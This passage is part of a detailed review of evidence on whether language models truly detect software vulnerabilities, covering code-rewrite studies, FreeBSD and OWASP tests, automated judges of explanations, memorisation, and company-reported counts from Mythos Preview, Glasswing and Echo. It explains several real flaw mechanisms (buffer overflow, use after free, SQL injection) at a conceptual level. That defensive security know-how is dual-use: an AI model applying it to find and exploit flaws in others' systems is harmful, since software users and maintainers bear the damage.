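Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, made neutral changes instead. They took 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, and applied 26 kinds of rewrite while leaving the faulty lines alone. Every program had to compile, and two people checked that its behaviour hadn't changed. A model got credit for finding a flaw only if it also gave the right cause. These are the F1 scores of four of the ten models:

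| Model | Original → rewritten | Original → rewritten, with the weakness type named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% → 58% | 87% → 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 23% | 96% → 80% |
| Grok 4 | 69% → 24% | 93% → 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% → 24% | 51% → 58% |

Across all ten models, the average drop was 26.7 points, or 14.5 if the prompt named the weakness type. Memorisation could explain part of this, since Juliet has been public for many years, but so could a reliance on how the code looks. It is also unclear from the study whether the original programs still had their give-away comments when the models saw them. If they did, losing those comments would account for some of the drop.

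Claude Sonnet 4 unexpectedly improved. Lu and colleagues found that it identified the rewrites as deliberate, and they suggest that its training had prepared it for them. But its recall rose from 52% to 79% while its precision fell from 51% to 46%, so it may just have reported the named weakness more often.

A stable verdict isn't necessarily correct. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, the models trained to write out their reasoning mostly lost no more than 1.12 F1 points when the researchers altered the code. But in almost every comparison they scored lower than the models trained without reasoning.

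### AISLE's FreeBSD test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected organisations, and presented several flaws the model had found. One was CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system. (In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to an area of memory than the area can hold.) In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether cheaper models could also find the FreeBSD flaw. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, the company whose scanner had found the flaws in HoF-Bench.

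The faulty function builds a message header in a 128-byte buffer. Fixed fields take up 32 bytes, leaving 96 for a credential that arrives over the network. The credential can be up to 400 bytes long, and the function copies it without checking that it fits. The fix adds that check.

In a single zero-shot prompt, Fort gave each model the function, told it that the credential came from the network and that the sender controlled its length, and asked for an assessment. All eight models found the overflow. They were GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b, Codestral 2508, Kimi K2, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemma 4 31B. Fort calls them small and cheap, and the smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time, though DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion in total. The two GPT-OSS models are too old to have memorised an advisory from 2026.

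After Fort published these results, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the patched function. Fort ran both versions three times on each of six models and added the results to the post on 9 April:

| Model | Found the flaw in the old version | Called the patched version safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
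| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models flagged the old version in all 18 runs and the patched version in 12 of 18. Gemma 4 31B also flagged the patched version in its only run on it. Three of the six models flagged both versions every time, so their perfect results on the old version don't show that they understood the missing check. They may have reacted to the general pattern of copying network data into a fixed buffer. Fort also suspects that the prompt encouraged the models to find something.

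Most of the false alarms came with the same mistaken argument, that the length could be negative and so pass the new check. FreeBSD defines the length as an unsigned number, which can't be negative. The definition is in another file, so a model that saw only the function might not have known this. But even if the length were signed, C would convert a negative value to a huge positive number before making this comparison, and the check would reject it.

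Scoring the verdicts correctly depends on the details of the answer key. Fort describes DeepSeek R1 as arguably the most precise model because it calculated that 88 bytes were left, whereas the others calculated 96, but 96 is presumably correct. The fix, as Fort describes it, accepts credentials of up to 96 bytes. If only 88 bytes were left, the patched function would still be vulnerable, and the "false alarms" would have been right for the wrong reason.

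Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part by picking out the right function from a huge codebase and explaining where its data came from. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what these models could do alone, but replies that a good scaffold also narrows the search and supplies context, and that both AISLE's system and Anthropic's do this.

That is a reasonable answer about finding the flaw, but it makes false alarms matter more. A scaffold would also send the model many safe functions that look suspicious. If the model flagged two thirds of 1,000 such functions, someone would have to sort through about 670 false reports. The real rate could be much lower, because a freshly patched function is about the hardest kind of safe code to recognise as safe. Fort agrees that the system around the model has to catch these errors.

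AISLE also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells a security system that can use different companies' models, and the post argues that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". Fort did publish the models' full answers and the unfavourable follow-up. But the post has no results for Mythos on the same two versions, so it can't show how the cheaper models compared with Mythos on this task.

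The models' results differed more clearly on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. By Fort's own grading, only GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole problem from one prompt, and Qwen3 32B classed the code as robust. Some of Fort's prompts contained hints, such as advice to consider what happens when a number wraps around.

### A safe query that looks like SQL injection

Fort's third test used a Java program from the OWASP Benchmark. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that a program then runs as part of a database command. The program appears to allow this, because it puts a variable called `bar` directly into a command. Whether it is vulnerable depends on where `bar` comes from:

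```java
valuesList.add("safe");
valuesList.add(param);        // the user's input
valuesList.add("moresafe");
valuesList.remove(0);
bar = valuesList.get(1);
```

Java numbers the items in a list from zero, so the steps work out like this:

| Step | Contents of the list |
|---|---|
| After the three additions | "safe", user's input, "moresafe" |
| After removing item 0 | user's input, "moresafe" |
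| Item 1 | "moresafe" |

The variable `bar` always contains the text "moresafe". The user's input never reaches the database command, so the program is safe, although a small change to the list could make it vulnerable.

Fort gave this program to more than 25 models, starting in May 2025. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right in all three of their runs, and DeepSeek R1 was right in all four. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were also right. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were wrong every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went through the list but concluded that item 1 was the user's input. GPT-OSS-120b worked through the list and still called the program critically vulnerable, so its verdict didn't follow from its analysis.

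Fort sees something close to "inverse scaling" in these results, with small models beating large ones. The evidence for that is thin because it comes from one short program, and many models had only one run. Several large models were right, and some small ones, such as Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano, were wrong. On the full OWASP Benchmark, o3 and GPT-5 did better than the other models Johnson and colleagues tested.

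Fort thinks the program was almost certainly in the models' training data, but models that had memorised the answer key would have called it safe. The models that called it vulnerable probably matched it to the usual pattern of SQL injection instead. An evaluator could pair the program with a version whose last line fetches item 0, which would make `bar` the user's input. This would be a very demanding test, because the verdict should reverse even though the two versions differ by a single character.

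### Comparing the stated reason with the known flaw

A correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a call to `sprintf`. The real flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which the model praised as "good practice". A developer who followed the model's explanation would probably have changed the harmless line and left the flaw in place.

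To measure how often this happens, they tested ten models on the vulnerable and patched versions of 114 real CVEs, using two prompts for each version, which produced 4,560 explanations. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and much weaker ones such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 then compared each explanation with a description of the known cause. An explanation could use different words, but it failed if it blamed the wrong variable or check, left out an essential step, or was too general.

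The models gave 2,394 correct verdicts, and GPT-5 judged the reason wrong in 725 of them (30.3%). That share was 34.6% with a basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the weakness type. With the basic prompt, Grok 4 wasn't much better than average, at 30.5%. Llama 3.1 8B found more than 80% of the vulnerable versions when only the verdict counted, but less than 10% when it also had to give the right cause.

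Only 52.5% of all the verdicts were correct, which is hardly better than guessing, so many of the correct ones were probably lucky and likely to come with poor reasons. The 30.3% figure describes this mixture of models and shouldn't be applied to a model that is usually right. The models got both the verdict and the reason right in 1,669 of 4,560 cases, or about 37%.

Every model also got both explanations right in fewer than 30% of pairs. The remaining pairs include some in which the model never identified the flaw, so this result doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model which correctly identifies a flaw fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time.

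Among the wrong explanations, errors in following the code and in logic were the most common. Models often ignored evidence against their conclusion, such as a check already in the code. Invented variables and function calls were less common, especially in the stronger models.

### Can an automated judge be trusted?

An error rate like 30.3% depends on which model judges the explanations. Lu and colleagues checked GPT-5 by having people review 400 of its decisions, half of them matches and half mismatches. GPT-5 had misjudged 9% of the explanations it rejected and 1.5% of those it accepted, so it was a little too strict. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, the share with wrong reasons falls from 30.3% to about 29%.

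GPT-5 also wrote the descriptions of the known causes, using the CVE records, the fixes and developers' discussions. This could have favoured explanations that resemble its own. As a check, two researchers worked out the causes of 100 flaws without seeing GPT-5's descriptions, and their findings matched its descriptions for all 100.

SecLLMHolmes used an earlier form of automated judge, which took the majority result from GPT-4's judgement and two measures of text similarity. In one check, GPT-4 alone judged 48 of 50 explanations correctly. The combined judge was less reliable, and wrongly accepted an explanation in 7 of 100 examples that the researchers examined. GPT-4 was also one of the models under test, so it judged its own explanations.

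### Checking an explanation step by step

Comparing an explanation with a known cause works only on flaws that someone has already explained. Hu and colleagues developed VERA, which checks an explanation against the code itself. Their example is a function that removes an entry from a cache, simplified here:

```c
cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
if (--e->refs == 0) {
    free(e->name);
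    free(e);
    audit_log("evicted", e->name);
}
```

The flaw is in the last call, which uses `e->name` after the program has freed it. A model reported a use after free, so its verdict and weakness type were both correct. But it flagged the wrong line, the one with `e->refs`, because it relied on the comment and treated `cache_remove` as freeing the entry, when the function only takes the entry out of an index.

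VERA makes a model fill in a structured record instead of writing free text. The model lists the relevant variables and memory operations, then the possible paths through the code and how each step changes the memory's state, for instance from "allocated" to "freed". Finally, it names any weaknesses and gives a verdict. Eight checks look for errors in the record, most of them ordinary program rules, though some use a language model. In the example, VERA would detect that the record leaves out the two real `free` calls and includes one that isn't in the code.

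Hu and colleagues applied this to 851 pairs of C and C++ functions and six models: Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 26B and Nemotron 3 Nano. To test VERA itself, they planted known errors in records that Sonnet 5 had written and counted how many VERA caught.

| Error in the record | Rate when the verdict is right | Rate when the verdict is wrong | Planted errors caught |
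|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or invented variable or operation | 51% | 48% | 53–68% |
| Step on a path that the record never defines | 23% | 22% | 100% |
| Missing step | 31% | 31% | 59–71% |
| Wrong change of state or wrong order | 39% | 39% | 100% |
| Conclusion that conflicts with the rest of the record | 64% | 59% | 100% |

These checks rarely raised an alarm about an error of a different kind. The checks that need a language model were much weaker. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the check for unsupported assumptions caught only 20% to 47% of planted errors, and Hu and colleagues left it out of their main results. The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers planted exactly the kinds of error the rules were written to find. Hu and colleagues answer that the same kinds of error occur naturally. They had three models describe the errors in 3,000 unaltered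 records in their own words, and nearly all the descriptions fitted VERA's categories.

Hu and colleagues found that errors in the models' records are as common with correct verdicts as with wrong ones, and conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. Another possible reading is that many of these errors are slips in filling out a long form, or that the models don't base their verdicts on the record, since errors that spoiled the analysis should be more common when the verdict is wrong. Either way, a record without errors isn't good evidence that the verdict is right.

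In 32% of pairs, the records for the vulnerable and patched versions contained the same errors. All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, compared with only 37 vulnerable functions that they all missed. The models again seem to be reacting to code that resembles a flaw.

The 87% miss rate that Hu and colleagues report for an ordinary language-model judge measures how much the judge and VERA disagree, not how many real reasoning errors the judge misses. They counted an error as missed if VERA had reported one and the ordinary judge hadn't, so the rate depends on VERA being right. The two also judged different texts, since the ordinary judge read free-form explanations.

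### Memorised explanations

A model that has memorised Heartbleed may also have memorised the reason for the flaw and the fix. It could pass both a test on patched pairs and a comparison with the known cause without analysing the code. The comparison might even favour a model that relies on memory, because Lu and colleagues based their descriptions partly on CVE records and commit messages, the texts a model is most likely to have memorised. VERA would have the same problem if the model filled in its record to fit an answer it already knew.

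Hu and colleagues read the models' free-form explanations by hand and found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned a CVE, a known fix or other outside knowledge in 44% of its answers. They judged 61% of these claims wrong. The other three models almost never cited such knowledge, but they may still have used it.

One of Hu and colleagues' examples shows how hard these claims are to judge. Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of a Linux function, `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, and cited CVE-2019-6974. They count this as an error because they classify that CVE as a reference-counting defect, not a use after free. But the National Vulnerability Database describes a reference-counting mistake in this same function that leads to a use after free, so Sonnet 5 had apparently memorised a real case. If the "patched" version dates from before the 2019 fix, Sonnet 5 may also have been right to flag it.

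Hu and colleagues also tested the models on CVEs from after their training cutoffs and found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors. This suggests that contamination doesn't cause the errors, but it doesn't show where the correct explanations on older cases came from. To find out, evaluators would need to compare the rate of correct explanations for CVEs from before and after each model's training cutoff.

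Evaluators could also edit the code so that the published explanation is no longer true. In the old FreeBSD function, for example, they could enlarge the buffer from 128 to 512 bytes without adding a length check. The header takes up 32 bytes, leaving 480, and a credential can't be longer than 400, so the function would be safe. The prompt would have to include the 400-byte limit for a model to work this out. A model that had memorised "missing length check" would probably still call the function vulnerable, while one that compared the sizes would not.

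## Previously unknown vulnerabilities as evidence

If a model finds an unpublished flaw in real software and the maintainers confirm it, the model is very unlikely to have memorised the case, because there was no published explanation to memorise. Models found thousands of apparently new flaws in 2026, so there is now a lot of this evidence. But nobody knows how many flaws the models missed, and most of the published counts come from companies that sell models or security products.

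### What a new flaw rules out

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned from benchmarks to real software to test the model, partly because it was already close to the top score on most of Anthropic's benchmarks, and partly because the researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model had analysed a known flaw or remembered it. They also ran their searches on systems without internet access, so the model couldn't look anything up.

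The argument works only if the flaw was unknown, and the lack of a CVE doesn't prove that. Someone may have described the flaw in a bug tracker, or fixed it in another copy of the code without mentioning security, and the model may have trained on the report or the fix. Once an advisory appears, the flaw is no longer a clean test for later models, as with the AI-found CVEs in HoF-Bench.

A model can still find a new flaw by pattern matching, because many new flaws repeat old ones in new places. zt-zip's 2026 path traversal flaw was the same type of mistake that its developers had fixed elsewhere in the library eight years earlier. In early November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 95 published CVE records for flaws that the company's models had found. About two thirds were out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes or uses after free, which are among the most familiar types.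 The share is this high partly because Anthropic looked for such flaws. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors because critical software is often written in C or C++ and such errors are easy to verify.

Some of the new flaws are closer to textbook examples than others. Fort tested eight cheaper models on a FreeBSD flaw, a missing length check before a copy, and all eight detected it when given the function. A flaw that Mythos Preview found in the video library FFmpeg is less obvious. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table showing which slice each block of pixels belongs to. In this table, 65,535 means "no slice", but the slice counter can also reach 65,535, so FFmpeg can treat an empty entry as part of a real slice. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010.

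Mixing up number sizes is a common mistake, so a general pattern may have led the model to the bug. It still had to work out what 65,535 meant in this particular program. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported that Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers but didn't uncover any new classes of vulnerability. This is consistent with the model recognising known types of mistake in unfamiliar code.

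### What the scaffold contributed

Anthropic's instruction to the model was close to a plain zero-shot prompt, a short paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability in the program. The scaffold did several other things:

- A model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the scaffold started with the most promising files.
- A separate agent worked on each file. It could read the rest of the code, run the program to test its suspicions, and add debugging code.
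- If the agent found something, it wrote a report with steps for reproducing the flaw.
- Another copy of the model read the report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

For memory errors, the agents could also use Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program accesses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues say this tool separates real memory errors from invented ones perfectly. They sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and all proved real. The model had the tool's help, however, and might not be as accurate on flaws that don't make a program crash, such as a missing permission check. Some real bugs also aren't vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 is credited with 22 Firefox vulnerabilities, so if those came from the same 112 reports, about four in five of the bugs weren't counted as security flaws.

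The number of discoveries also depends on how many times the model is run, so even an unreliable model can produce a long list. A model with a 1% chance of finding a flaw on each run, for example, would have about a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 300 independent runs. Anthropic ran its scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000, and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems.

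A fairer comparison of models keeps the scaffold and the number of runs the same. Anthropic did this by running each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. This is decent evidence that the newer model itself contributed something, although a crash isn't necessarily a vulnerability and one run of Mythos Preview may have used more computing power.

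### Epoch AI's review

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) on an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. Epoch AI calls this a major advance.

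The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for it that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it used CVE records from 21 notable organisations. The number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April, when Anthropic announced the model, and 262% above it in May.

Spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, its programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. To test this, an evaluator would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

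Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantages were probably fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws mattered. The ability to exploit flaws may explain the reduction in false positives, since a model that can demonstrate an attack in a test environment can check its report before sending it.

### Who confirmed the Glasswing flaws

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that in the programme's first weeks Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Partners usually judged the flaws in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found in Firefox 150 while testing the model, which is strong confirmation because a developer has little reason to fix an imaginary flaw. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered the false positive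 rate better than that of human testers, but the update doesn't give the rate.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It brought in six outside security firms, which checked most of the reports that were reviewed. By May, the firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 reports that the model rated high or critical, and found 1,587 (90.6%) valid. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid.

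These rates are high, but "valid" reports include flaws that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is rarely reachable. A valid report therefore may not describe a vulnerability that is both new and important.

The 94.2% also covers only the candidates the firms had reviewed, about 17% of the 37,966 the models produced, and Anthropic gives priority to the more serious ones. The valid share of the total would be 16% if every other candidate were false and 99% if every other candidate were real. The true figure is probably much closer to 99% than to 16%, but the published data aren't enough to determine it.

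It is also unclear at what stage a finding counts as a candidate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage, but the dashboard describes candidates as findings added to a list for human review. If the scaffold's final agent had already removed weak reports from that list, the 94.2% figure would apply to the filtered output, not the model's first judgement.

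### What maintainers and trackers recorded

The maintainers' responses are a separate check. In late May, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed Anthropic's early figures to a mailing list on open-source security. They have grown a lot since:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
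| Flaws patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

By November, the findings had also received 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and some had received both. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports, but a reply doesn't mean they agreed. The 629 patches are the most reliable figure, though they probably understate how many reports were right, because fixes take time and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it.

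Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public list of findings about five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. The list showed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt the 91.4% valid rate that Anthropic was reporting at the time.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the 245 withdrawn entries can't all be treated as false reports. Anthropic also withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known or if someone edits the text. But the counts are best treated as approximate. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 patched flaws while its detailed list showed only 202, and that two of its lists had different numbers of CVEs. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reports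 duplicated its own earlier ones.

Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. These may still be genuine discoveries if the patch came after the model's search. The date of a search matters because a flaw can become known while the report awaits review.

The model's severity ratings were less reliable than its reports. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 reports that the model rated high or critical, and they confirmed that rating for only 62.4%. Garrity compared findings that had ratings from both the model and the maintainers. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers may know that a faulty function is hard to reach in practice, but they may also underrate flaws in their own software.

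The result was different for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Mythos Preview produced five findings, and curl's maintainers accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while Garrity counts three false positives and one ordinary bug. Precision is 20% either way, but five findings are too few for a reliable estimate. Several AI tools had reportedly scanned curl before, so there may have been few flaws left to find, which would lower any detector's precision.

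Outsiders can't check most of the Glasswing findings, because Anthropic withholds details until maintainers have had time to fix the vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that this amounts to asking for trust. For many findings, Anthropic publishes a hash, which is a code calculated from the full report. When it releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash, but not that the report is correct.

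### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, which runs an estimated 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation urged everyone who runs PHP to update immediately in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The project's own developers had therefore confirmed both flaws, which is about the best evidence available that they were real.

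According to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), OpenAI said that the security firm Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two flaws. News reports presented both as discoveries by AI, and some headlines suggest a larger role for the model than OpenAI described. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called the finding one of the most consequential that AI had made in security. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported OpenAI's claim that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did.

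One of the flaws, CVE-2026-109618, wasn't entirely new either. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces it to an external security audit in 2024. PHP's developers knew about the problem but didn't know of any way to use it to run code on a server, and they couldn't agree on a fix. A review by AI companies in August 2026 made them take it more seriously.

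Memorisation isn't ruled out for this flaw, because a model could have trained on the audit's findings or the developers' discussions if any of them were public. The review may still have contributed something new by showing that the flaw was more dangerous than the developers had thought, but that is different from discovering it.

The case also can't be used to calculate precision. Two reports were correct and very important, but the calculation also requires knowing how many reports from the same audits PHP's developers rejected.

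### Echo's comparison of three models

Recall is even harder to measure, because it depends on the total number of flaws in the code, including those nobody has found. Comparing what different models find in the same code can at least show that each misses many flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes such a comparison, which the security vendor Echo published in November 2026.

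Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three established open-source projects, with the same scaffold and the same validation process for each model. They produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that nobody could reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained:

| Found by | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One model only | 100 | 83% |
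| Two models | 20 | 17% |
| All three models | 1 | 1% |

Many of the removed findings may have been correct reports of an issue already on the list, and Mitchell's account doesn't separate these from the false ones. Dividing 121 by 446 gives 27%, but for this reason the figure is not a measure of precision.

The table does put an upper limit on the models' recall. The three models reported the 121 issues a total of 143 times (100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1), or about 48 issues per model. If all 121 were real, the average model found 39% of them, and its recall would be lower still if the code contained issues that no model reported.

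The overlap also allows a very rough estimate of the total. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the total number of flaws is approximately

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

In Echo's results, pairs of models shared about 7.7 issues on average. If each model had found 48, the formula would give 48 × 48 ÷ 7.7, or about 300 issues, of which roughly 180 would be undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if all three models tended to find the same easy flaws. It would be too high if many of the 121 issues found, which Echo calls potential issues, aren't real, because models are less likely to share a mistake than a genuine discovery.

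The models also overrated severity. They classed 55 of the issues as high or critical, and automated testing confirmed 31 of these as high. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos 5.1 rated it high and GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Echo's final rating was low.

Mythos 5.1 had the most validated findings, but its search cost $303, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. HoF-Bench showed that the same model can find different flaws on different runs, so some of the differences between the three models' findings may be variation between runs. A good control would be to run GPT-5.6 Sol ten times, for about the same money as the Mythos 5.1 search, and count how many more validated findings it produced.

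Echo hasn't named the projects because it is still reporting the flaws to their maintainers, so outsiders can't check the results yet. The company also has an interest in its conclusion that customers still need help validating and fixing flaws once they are found.

### Flaws that only the company knew about

An evaluator can also measure recall on a company's private flaws, as Dozono and colleagues did with Teamscale. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did this at Airbnb in November 2026, in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026). They collected confirmed flaws from Airbnb's bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reports), hired security testers and Airbnb's own engineers.

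In one task, the model reviewed the code change that had introduced a flaw. In the other, it audited the code as it stood just before the fix. GPT-5.5 then compared the model's findings with the original report and counted the flaw as found if acting on the findings would have largely fixed it.

| Model | Found when reviewing the change (40 flaws) | Found when auditing the code (49 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
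| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

Memorised advisories are unlikely to explain these results, since the flaws came from internal records. The models found many of the flaws, even though none of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. However, the prompt listed the files to check, apparently those that the fix had changed, so the models didn't have to search the whole codebase. It also included worked examples of common flaws, so the audit wasn't strictly zero-shot.

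The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Each model ran only once per task, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, the only significant difference was between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in reviewing changes. GPT-5.5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own findings.

The scaffold and prompt also affected recall. The prompt for code changes instructed the models to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a doubtful one. Opus 4.7 returned no findings for 12 of the 40 changes without opening a file. When the audit prompt required a wider search, Opus 4.7 explored almost three times as much and found a larger share of the flaws.

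Public documentation of a flaw didn't guarantee that a model would detect it. In three cases, GPT-5.5 read a file that used the SnakeYAML library in a way known to be unsafe and reported nothing. The danger has had its own CVE since 2022, so the model had very probably trained on descriptions of it. Sonnet 4.6 reliably detected the same mistake.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri deliberately didn't measure precision, because a finding that matches no internal report may be either a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody at Airbnb has noticed. In one audit, Sonnet 4.6 missed the recorded flaw but reported eight missing permission checks nearby, all of which could be real. The measured recall covers only flaws that people or existing tools had already found, and a model might do worse on subtler flaws that nobody has found.

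### The burden on maintainers

Someone has to check every report, and in open-source projects this is often a volunteer. *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI's June announcement of a programme to help maintainers, acknowledges that many already had to sort through more reports in the same limited time. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by OpenAI's partner in the programme, the security firm Trail of Bits, attributes the extra work to a flood of findings from frontier models that mix real vulnerabilities with plausible false positives.

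Security engineers review the programme's findings before maintainers see them. In its first week, the programme found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports. A proposed change can save a maintainer from writing a fix, but the maintainer still has to check that it is correct.

Anthropic says maintainers have faced a "deluge" of poor AI-generated reports from elsewhere, and that some asked it to report its own findings more slowly. By November, it had sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside check, in some cases at their request. Assessing these at an hour each would take about 80 weeks of full-time work. Nobody has published how many of them the maintainers rejected, which would be more informative than the 94.2% figure for reviewed findings.

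Most of this evidence comes from companies that run such programmes and benefit from presenting their own reports as the careful ones. The curl result comes from the project's maintainers and is more mixed. They decided that four of Mythos Preview's five reports were not vulnerabilities but, according to Epoch AI, also remarked on how few false positives there were. Four wrong reports are easy to deal with, but at the same 20% precision, a thousand reports would lead to 800 wasted investigations.

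Correct reports also take work to resolve. In the programme's early months, high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. PHP's developers spent far longer on CVE-2026-109618, because the possible fixes risked breaking existing software and few people understood that part of the code well enough to choose a fix.
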